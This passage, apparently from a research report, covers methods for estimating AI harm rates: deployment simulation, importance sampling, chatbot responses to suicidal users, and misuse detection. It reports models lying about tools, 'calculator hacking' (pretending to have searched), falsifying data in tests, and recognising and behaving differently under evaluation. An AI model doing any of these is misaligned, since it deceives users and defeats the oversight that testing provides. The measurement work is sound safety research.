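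The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a crude forecast that put the common categories above the rare ones would have correlated well, because the real rates varied so widely. GPT-5.4's ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

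On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, though it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. The assumption of no change was hard to beat because many rates hardly moved. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An analyst making a forecast doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

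The simulation's accuracy varied by category. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the real figure was 207. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11, still too low but much closer.

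To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, a test in which a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. They found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Engineers can probably make the copy more faithful, but the estimate will remain untested until they use the improved copy to forecast another release.

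The forecasts also share a source of error with the results used to check them, because the same classifier labelled both. If the classifier missed half of all harassment, the forecast and measured rates would both be half the true rate, and they would still match. The study is good evidence that simulation can predict what this classifier will flag, but the analyst still has to correct for the classifier's mistakes.

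### Estimating failures too rare to see

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Some failures are that rare because few users create the conditions for them, and companies can oversample conversations where those conditions occur. Others are rare because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful reply.

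In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied this second kind of rarity. They put 313 harmful questions, with no tricks to get around the safety training, to five fairly small models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Someone who asks once will still usually get a safe answer, so these higher figures aren't failure rates either.

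Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and even that many will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million. The researchers instead used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then weighted each harmful answer to correct for the alteration. For *k* sampled answers, the estimate is

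failure probability = (1/*k*) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model).

Suppose the original model can give only one harmful answer, and gives it with probability 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from this model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the altered version gives that answer half the time, 500 samples from it will contain about 250 harmful answers. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

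A real model can give many different harmful answers, each with a different weight. If the altered version rarely gives the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give, a few heavily weighted samples will dominate the estimate, and it will vary widely from one set of samples to the next. The researchers therefore searched for the altered version whose answers best matched the original's harmful ones.

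With 1,000 samples per question, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. Across their experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could check only the more common failures against the original model's answers. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 answers are too few to confirm or refute a probability that small.

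The estimates also varied enormously with the wording of a question. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ordinary ways each. For one question, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering the original wording harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. If one in 1,000 people who asked that question used the worst wording, they alone would receive about 190 harmful answers for every million times it was asked, and an analyst who tested only the original would miss nearly all of the risk.

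Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new questions. If a share *F* of questions have a failure probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new questions exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. For example, if one question in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions will. Predictions based on 30% of the rewordings were accurate for the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably fell on both sides, while real users would ask questions unlike any in the sample.

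The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to ChatGPT or Claude. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. The method estimates the failure rate for a given question, so the analyst still has to find out how often people ask that question.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, some of them from users trying out the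 model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's account of the study.

The researchers also looked for signs of test awareness in the reasoning the model writes before answering. In tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples contained explicit reasoning about being in such a test, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

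Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) describes safety tests in which AI models controlled simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Even if awareness caused the whole difference and appeared in a fifth of episodes, it would lower the measured rate only from 39% to 36%. Awareness may not have been the cause, since an obviously staged hazard could both look like a test and call for more caution. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulated test and that the testers probably wanted the risky action, which it then took. The study found that test awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes.

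Other evidence is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers artificially raised or lowered a model's awareness of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In other experiments, adding or removing written statements of awareness had little or no effect. The paper also warns that counting such statements may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

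*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, but it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how a model interprets the test, so an overall rate of awareness can mislead.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias its failure rate in either direction. It may behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or more recklessly because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. Both are possible in the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI reports. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested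 in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite worry about its cybersecurity exercises. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the 12% would overstate the danger in real use. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. Until researchers know which effect is larger, they can't treat a test result as an upper or lower limit.

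Deployment simulation reduces the problem but may not remove it. OpenAI used a newer version of the method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of that gap may reflect differences between models, because several models produced the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the comparison, but either model may have been aware of a test without writing so in its reasoning.

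### How red-team findings help with estimates

With a single confirmed failure, red-teamers can show that a harm is possible before it appears in any log. Deployment simulation is weaker here because it reuses past conversations, and people may use a more capable model in new ways. OpenAI still considers red-teaming necessary for harms that are rare but severe.

Analysts can also use red-team findings to decide what to look for in provider logs, since a classifier can count only the behaviour that its instructions describe. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and once researchers had described it, they could count it in later releases. A failure found by a red team can likewise lead to a new category, and the company can then search its old logs for cases it had missed.

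Hard prompts can sometimes provide a rough upper limit on how often a model fails in real use. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks about medicine doses, and a model fails on 5% of a red team's hardest questions about them. If ordinary dose questions are easier, they produce at most 50 failures per million requests overall. But this holds only while the prompts are harder than what real users send. GPT-5.4 failed on none of OpenAI's hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, implying an upper limit of zero, yet in real use it gave about 11 failing replies of this kind per 100,000. Chance may explain part of the difference, since even 300 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. Developers may also have fixed the weaknesses that the old prompts exposed, while users found others.

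## Combining the sources in a worked estimate of chatbot responses to suicidal users

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an American user sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They combined a figure from provider logs with test results and market data, and compared the result with incident databases.

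### The calculation

The researchers started from ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024. About 18% were American, and ChatGPT received roughly 75% of visits to the main chatbot sites. If the other sites had the same proportion of Americans, all chatbots together had 140 × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million, weekly American users. The figure for December 2025 is about 243 million.

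They then took OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every chatbot in every month. For January 2024, that gives 51,000 conversations a week, or 221,000 a month. Finally, they multiplied by the share of bad responses. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated GPT-5. The estimate for January 2024 is therefore about 133,000 bad responses. The researchers had no data on models before GPT-4o, so the 60% is an assumption for the first months of 2024.

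The table repeats the calculation for both years. It assumes that ChatGPT's users grew linearly from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million in January 2025, and then linearly to 850 million in December 2025. It also assumes that ChatGPT's share of visits stayed at 75% in 2024 and then fell steadily to 63%.

| Period | Average weekly American users | Conversations with suicidal users | Share of bad responses | Bad responses |
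|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 114 million | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August–September 2025 | 182 million | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 225 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.35 million |

The 2025 rows add up to about 12 million conversations and 3.9 million bad responses, close to the published totals. Exposure tripled while bad responses grew to about 1.7 times their earlier number, so the rate of bad responses fell to about 56% of its earlier level.

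Bad responses peak at about 615,000 in July 2025 and fall to 126,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024, even though there were seven times as many conversations with suicidal users. Someone who saw only the yearly totals would miss this fall and think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

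The estimate defines harm as exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. The number of users and the 0.15% barely affect the result. The conclusion that chatbots became safer depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8%.

### How often chatbots respond badly

Those three percentages come from OpenAI's results on conversations it labelled "challenging" and had selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. In OpenAI's automated test, the August version of GPT-5 failed 23% of the time and the October version 9%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the same two versions on other difficult prompts. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on prompts about intent to self-harm, and from 19.5% to 11.0% on prompts about instructions for it. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses in real traffic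 fell by 65%. Across these measures, the relative reduction ranges from 44% to 65%.

The evidence for the earlier drop, from 60% to 20%, is weaker. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses to challenging conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction. If the clinicians' figure is right, and the automated test is right about the change from August to October, the average rate in 2025 was 15% lower than in 2024, not 44% lower. But the August version would then have been worse than GPT-4o, so the two tests may not be comparable.

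A larger uncertainty is how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations. If they fail a tenth as often as in the challenging ones, the totals drop to 0.24 million for 2024 and 0.4 million for 2025. No source measures this ratio for chatbots in general, but three give some idea of the failure rate in real conversations.

The first source is OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues found self-harm failures in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5's "Thinking" version, and OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 50 of every 100,000 messages. If every failure was a reply to one of those messages, about 11% of the replies to them were bad. That is probably too high, because it is twice the model's failure rate on OpenAI's hard prompts. Some of the failures may have been in conversations that OpenAI didn't count as suicidal, such as requests for fiction. The figure also doesn't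 cover GPT-4o, which was the default model during the months that account for most of the estimated harm.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people whose chatbot use had become entangled with delusions. When these users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time and discouraged it 56.4% of the time. The bad-response rate is 9.9% if only encouragement or facilitation counts, but 43.6% if a failure to discourage also counts, as it does for Mengesha and colleagues. With 4 million conversations in 2024, the first definition gives 0.4 million bad responses and the second 1.7 million. These users had unusually troubled conversations, so the rates are probably higher than normal. But they are rates per message, and a long conversation is more likely to include at least one bad reply.

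The third source, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), used a random sample of 20,000 conversations, but only from Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. A language model flagged possible suicide risk or self-injury in the sample. Clinicians reviewed the flagged cases that Ash's own safety classifier had missed and found three in which the user received no crisis resources. In a separate blind review of 600 random conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicide risk or self-injury, which implies about 200 in the full sample.

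Three failures in 200 is 1.5%, but with only six confirmed cases, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 4%. This rate probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT. On one set of suicide and self-harm prompts, Ash gave harmful responses 0.4% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5. A chatbot can also give out a helpline number and still respond badly.

### Counting OpenAI twice

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching cases and to estimate how many cases each entry represented. The search found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which testers had provoked bad responses, and three were composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. The estimated total rose from 2 cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and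 110,025 in 2025.

Two composite entries account for almost the entire increase. One covers chatbot characters that appeared to be designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The main estimate already relies on OpenAI's figures, so treating the database total as confirmation would count them twice. The OpenAI entry also counts distressed users, not bad responses.

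The researchers use the database only as a lower limit and describe its counts as unrepresentative but "directionally consistent" with their estimate. Without the composites and safety tests, the count rises from two people to six. Their search of the OECD's incident monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing composites and duplicates left one person for 2024 and four for 2025. The two databases draw on much of the same news, so the second increase adds little evidence to the first.

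Such small numbers can't establish a trend. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, at least six of the eight would fall in 2025 about 14% of the time. The researchers' software is supposed to report no trend when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two. Eight cases are also too few to show whether chatbots became safer. If use tripled and the risk per conversation stayed constant, we would expect two cases in 2024 and six in 2025. If the risk fell as much as the estimate implies, we would expect three and five.

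The double counting has little effect on the published estimate of 4 million, but it could matter if the estimate were lower. The method discards any simulated value below the database count of 110,025, which makes no difference to an estimate as high as the published one. But if chatbots failed a hundredth as often in ordinary conversations as in the challenging ones, the estimate would be 40,000. Discarding the values below 110,025 would then raise it almost threefold, partly because the database had repeated OpenAI's count of distressed users.

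### Why the trend may be right when the totals are wrong

A bias that multiplies both years' figures by the same factor cancels out of the trend, so an analyst needs to know only that the bias stayed the same, not how large it was. The table shows how the estimate changes under several different assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Bad responses, 2024 | Bad responses, 2025 | Growth in bad responses | Rate in 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
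|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 1.7 times | 0.56 |
| Ordinary conversations fail a tenth as often as challenging ones | 0.24 million | 0.40 million | 1.7 times | 0.56 |
| The share of users with suicidal conversations was half as high in 2024 | 1.2 million | 4.0 million | 3.3 times | 0.56 |
| Other companies' chatbots stayed at 60% | 2.4 million | 5.1 million | 2.1 times | 0.71 |
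| The clinicians' 52% is the right improvement on GPT-4o | 2.4 million | 6.1 million | 2.5 times | 0.85 |
| Ordinary conversations fail a tenth as often as challenging ones in 2024, but a fifth as often in 2025 | 0.24 million | 0.80 million | 3.3 times | 1.11 |

The scenario in the third row is a realistic possibility. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. If people also became more willing to confide suicidal thoughts, applying the 0.15% figure to both years overstates the 2024 total and understates the growth, but doesn't affect the rate of bad responses.

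In the last row, the apparent improvement disappears because the test overstates failures less in 2025 than in 2024. A change in that overstatement by a factor of 1.8 would be enough to cancel the improvement, and larger changes have happened since. Williams and colleagues report that between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, self-harm failures fell from 7.2% to 1.3% on OpenAI's hard prompts, but only from 5.5 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies in real traffic. The ratio of real failures to test failures therefore rose by a factor of 3.7, though the traffic rates come from small numbers of cases.

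Results on other tests can move in a different direction from rates in real use. On Stamatis and colleagues' suicide and self-harm prompts, harmful responses rose from 12% for GPT-5 to 44% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 29% for GPT-5.2. The rate in ChatGPT's traffic hardly changed across the same three releases, at 5.6, 5.5 and 5.0 per 100,000 replies. The traffic figures are for the "Thinking" versions, which may not be the versions tested with the prompts.

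OpenAI's traffic estimate supports the test results for the change from August to October 2025. But most of the difference between the two years comes from the drop from 60% to 20% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and OpenAI gives no traffic figure for that drop. The rate of bad responses probably fell, since the automated tests and the clinicians' judgments both indicate a decrease, but it could have fallen by much less than 44%.

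Mengesha and colleagues assume that each year's harm figure is accurate to within a factor of 2 and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5, then run simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The rate of bad responses falls in about 82% of the simulations and rises in about 14%. Because the direction is uncertain, their method moves more weight to "unclassifiable". The published weights are 59% for "mitigating", meaning that exposure rose while the rate fell, 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

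The simulations draw harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both, so it would cancel out of the rate. If the simulations accounted for this, the weight for "mitigating" would rise to about 80%. However, the simulations allow only limited changes in the test's bias between years, which makes a change as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 very unlikely.

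### Applying the tests for agreement

Most of the evidence depends on OpenAI. The company supplied the 0.15% figure, the test results and the statement behind one of the large composite entries, and the estimate of all American users starts from the number of ChatGPT users. Even the check against real traffic relies on OpenAI's classifiers. A survey would have different errors, but it would need to measure the same thing. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Its definition of harmful chatbot behaviour includes reinforcing an ungrounded belief, so its results can't be used for the share of bad responses to suicidal users. Nearly 95% of the participants had also had a mental health diagnosis, so they don't represent users in general.

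Challenging test conversations and false alarms in the 0.15% bias the 4 million figure upward. Two other problems bias it downward. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question also includes people who seek help with suicidal thoughts but have no plan. The calculation also counts only one conversation a week for each user in the 0.15%.

Definitions alone can change an exposure estimate more than twentyfold. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, of which 0.21% were about mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a loose one. The study's classifier had a specificity of 95% on hand-labelled conversations. If that held for the whole collection, false positives alone could account for the higher figure. The 4 million is neither an upper nor a lower limit, because so many of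 the errors are of unknown size.

The incident databases fail the test of whether a source's contents would have been different if the truth had been different. They mostly record deaths, lawsuits and public controversies, so they could easily have held the same handful of cases whether chatbots gave 400,000 bad responses or 4 million.

Selective choices could also have affected the estimate. OpenAI decided which tests to publish and often reported relative improvements instead of failure rates, so Mengesha and colleagues had to choose how to convert those improvements into percentages. They could reduce this problem by publishing the totals that each available test implies.

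The size of the US population limits exposure. In an appendix, the researchers put the number of American adults who use the internet at about 249 million, only slightly above their figure of 243 million weekly chatbot users. The second figure is possible because it includes children and counts anyone who uses two chatbots twice. But if people divide their conversations between several chatbots, they are less likely to have a suicidal conversation with any given one. The estimated threefold growth in exposure is therefore probably too high, although this doesn't affect the rate of bad responses.

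### Formal evidence synthesis

Epidemiologists often combine incomplete sources in a single statistical model, a method called evidence synthesis. The model specifies how each source depends on the quantities of interest, and estimates all of those quantities together. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, discuss a model of HIV among women at prenatal clinics that uses 12 sources. It divides the women into those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who inject drugs, and everyone else:

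overall prevalence = sum over groups (share of women in the group × prevalence in the group).

Some sources measure one part of this equation, such as the size of a group. Others measure a combination of parts, such as the overall prevalence, which was 0.25% (254 cases among 102,287 women). Because the equation connects the parts, evidence about one group limits what can be true of the others.

This can reveal sources that contradict each other. In one survey 12 of 882 women injected drugs, and in another 10 of 473 such women had HIV. Multiplying the two shares gives about 29 women per 100,000 who injected drugs and had HIV. Other sources imply about 49 infected women per 100,000 who were not born in sub-Saharan Africa, so women who inject drugs would make up 59% of them. But data on types of the virus imply only about 5%, and records of diagnosed cases imply 24%.

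To check a source for conflict, Presanis and colleagues estimate the same quantity twice, once from that source alone and once from all the others. They simulate many plausible values from each estimate and subtract one set from the other. If nearly all the differences fall on the same side of zero, the evidence conflicts. In the HIV model, this check found conflict in the two surveys of women who inject drugs. The check doesn't show which side is wrong, so the analyst has to investigate and then drop a source, widen its margin of error or model its bias.

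A model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England shows how to include a bias. Surveillance systems missed some cases, so the model treated their counts as an unknown fraction of the true number:

recorded cases ≈ true cases × share recorded.

The bias term is the share recorded, which the researchers could estimate for deaths from a capture–recapture study. They also compared evidence from blood surveys about how many people had become ill with evidence from records of medical consultations and severe cases. The two conflicted for children but not for adults. The adult blood samples were so small that they were compatible with almost any number, so the lack of conflict was weak evidence that the sources agreed.

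Some sources can't be checked against the others. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) describes another HIV model in which the data on undiagnosed infections could not conflict with anything, because the remaining sources could not separately estimate the total number of infections and the share diagnosed. OpenAI's 0.15% can't be checked either, because no other source measures the same share of ChatGPT's users. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) looks for checks that reveal more about the nature of a conflict, but they would still need a second source to compare with OpenAI's figure.

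A model for chatbots would need the equation that corrects a classifier's flagged rate for its mistakes, and at least two more:

test failure rate = *b* × ordinary failure rate

bad responses = users × true share × conversations per affected user × ordinary failure rate.

Here the true share is the proportion of users who have suicidal conversations, and *b* is chatbots' failure rate in the test divided by their failure rate in ordinary conversations. Suppose an analyst's best guess for *b* is 10, with 95% confidence that it lies between 1 and 100, and that the exposure figure is accurate to within a factor of 3. The estimate for 2025 becomes 400,000, with a range from about 30,000 to 5 million. The top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, so under the rules of Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst should decline to give an estimate.

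Clinicians could narrow the range by reading a representative sample of conversations. Suppose they read 400 from 2025 in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, and find bad responses in 24. The ordinary failure rate is then 6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The estimate becomes 0.7 million, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 2.3 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about exposure.

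If one conversation in 2,000 involves a suicidal user, a company would have to search about 800,000 random conversations to find 400 that do. The company could use a classifier, but clinicians would also need to check some of the conversations the classifier didn't flag, as Stamatis and colleagues did on a small scale. Several companies would have to do this every month with the same definitions. The trend since 2024 would remain uncertain unless they still had conversations from that year.

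To improve the exposure figure, companies would have to publish how many Americans use their chatbots and how many conversations each affected user has. Researchers could also ask a random sample of Americans whether they had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the past week, and which chatbot they told. Despite the usual weaknesses of surveys, this would give a second measure of the share that OpenAI puts at 0.15%, so researchers could test that figure with a conflict check.

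## Estimating deliberate misuse, where the users hide

Fraudsters and hackers have a strong reason to evade an AI company's classifier, because the company will close their accounts if it detects them, while people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts have little reason to do so. Dead Romans could not react to being counted, so the nearest Roman parallel is the young men who hid from the Egyptian census to avoid the poll tax. That census came only once every fourteen years, but an AI company can change its detection methods at any time, and offenders can adapt each time it does.

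### How the bias responds to detection

The number of accounts a company bans for misuse depends on its own detection as well as on the offenders:

accounts banned = offenders on the service × accounts per offender × share of accounts detected.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a chatbot with one account each, and the company detects and bans 20% of the accounts, or 200. Better software then raises the detection rate to 50%, so the company bans 500 accounts, although there is no more fraud than before. In response, 600 of the fraudsters move to a rival's chatbot or to a model they run themselves. The other 400 spread their work over two accounts each, which makes them harder to spot, and the detection rate falls to 25%. The company again bans 200 accounts, although 60% of the fraudsters have left its chatbot and all 1,000 are still active.

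A constant detection rate would cancel out of a trend. An analyst can't assume the rate is constant here, because the company is trying to raise it and the offenders are trying to lower it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who apparently carried out an influence campaign without ChatGPT's help. In mid-October 2025, the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but it refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, but none seemed to come from the company's models. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models that the operation ran on its own computers.

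A log of refusals would record this as prevented misuse. OpenAI learned otherwise only because the user came back. An offender who moved to another model and stayed there would leave a single refused request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly finds offenders who appear to use several models. One firm's records may therefore contain only part of an operation, and combining several firms' records may count it more than once.

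Some offenders hide behind other people's accounts. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), a security company's report on attacks against its customers, reports that criminals sell API keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. An API key is a code that lets software use a company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole such a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An analyst who counted offenders by their keys would have wrongly included the key's owner, who was a victim of the hackers.

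Other users disguise the model's output. OpenAI found that some users running propaganda campaigns asked for text without long dashes, or removed the dashes before publishing, because readers associate them with AI. Researchers who search the web for AI-written propaganda will therefore miss careful campaigns more often than careless ones.

### What the companies' threat reports contain

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of its models' abilities. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The proportions of spies, fraudsters and propagandists in the report therefore can't be used to estimate their proportions among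 all offenders.

The cases are better evidence of what offenders can do. One suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild any that the products recognised. One affiliate of a criminal collective broke into a single software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred less protected models or used these without getting caught. We can't tell from the absence of cases which explanation is right.

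OpenAI likewise publishes case studies instead of rates. Its evidence about harm often comes from the offenders. One network posed as a dating agency to defraud young Indonesian men, and its messages to ChatGPT suggested it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim. Scam workers who report to a boss may exaggerate, and OpenAI can't see the victims' bank accounts.

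The volume of AI-written material is also a poor measure of its effect. A user linked to a Russian propaganda network generated seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI traced six of them to different accounts on X. The most viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The difference in followers probably explains most of the difference in views.

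Companies also share leads with each other. OpenAI began investigating one Russian campaign about African politics after a tip from Meta, which removed the campaign's Facebook pages. If both companies list such a campaign in their threat reports, both entries come from one discovery.

### What a rise among banned accounts can mean

Anthropic has published one statistical analysis of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the offender's profile, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

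Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, and the rise was 22.6. But the share among banned accounts depends on whom Anthropic catches, much as the ages on Roman tombstones depend on whom families chose to commemorate. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds, the number of riskier accounts for each low-risk one:

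odds among banned accounts = odds among all offenders × (share of riskier offenders banned / share of low-risk offenders banned).

The odds rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. Riskier offenders may have become 2.5 times as common relative to low-risk ones, or Anthropic may have become 2.5 times as good at catching them relative to the others. Any combination of the two that multiplies to 2.5 fits the data equally well.

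Suppose there are 1,000 offenders in each half of the year, 335 of them riskier and 665 low-risk. In the first half, the company bans 20% of each group, or 67 riskier accounts and 133 low-risk ones, so riskier accounts make up 33.5% of the bans. In the second half, it bans 51% of the riskier offenders and still 20% of the others, or 171 riskier accounts and 133 low-risk ones. The riskier share of bans rises to 56%, although the offenders are as dangerous as before.

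Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But they argue that offenders also changed their behavior, with more of them using Claude inside networks they had already entered. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more frequent, while development of attack tools became 12% less frequent. But these figures come from the same banned accounts. If Anthropic had only become better at spotting intruders inside a network, both the techniques and the risk scores would have shifted in the same way.

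The scores could also have risen because of changes at Anthropic. They depend partly on the company's safety classifiers and on how much help the model gave. A more capable version of Claude could raise the score of an offender whose skills and aims had not changed. The danger would have increased, but not because worse people had started using the service.

Guru and colleagues also chose the 832 accounts from a larger set that Anthropic had banned, keeping those with enough detail to identify the techniques. Four fifths of the chosen accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Hackers may well prefer Claude Code, but a long agent task probably also leaves a fuller record than a short chat, which would make its users more likely to qualify for the study.

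Guru and colleagues also write that the number of offenders is growing. The rise in the riskier share can't establish that, because that share could rise even if the number of offenders fell. Anthropic could provide stronger evidence by running its March 2025 detection software on the whole year's traffic and counting only the accounts it flagged. This count would still miss offenders who had learned to evade the old software, but improvements in detection would no longer affect the trend.

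Verizon, an American telecommunications company, used 11 months of the same data in its 2026 data breach report. Mengesha and colleagues cite its finding that the median offender sought help with about 15 techniques. Guru and colleagues report a median of 16 for the full year. The two figures are close because they describe almost the same accounts.

### What fraud victims report

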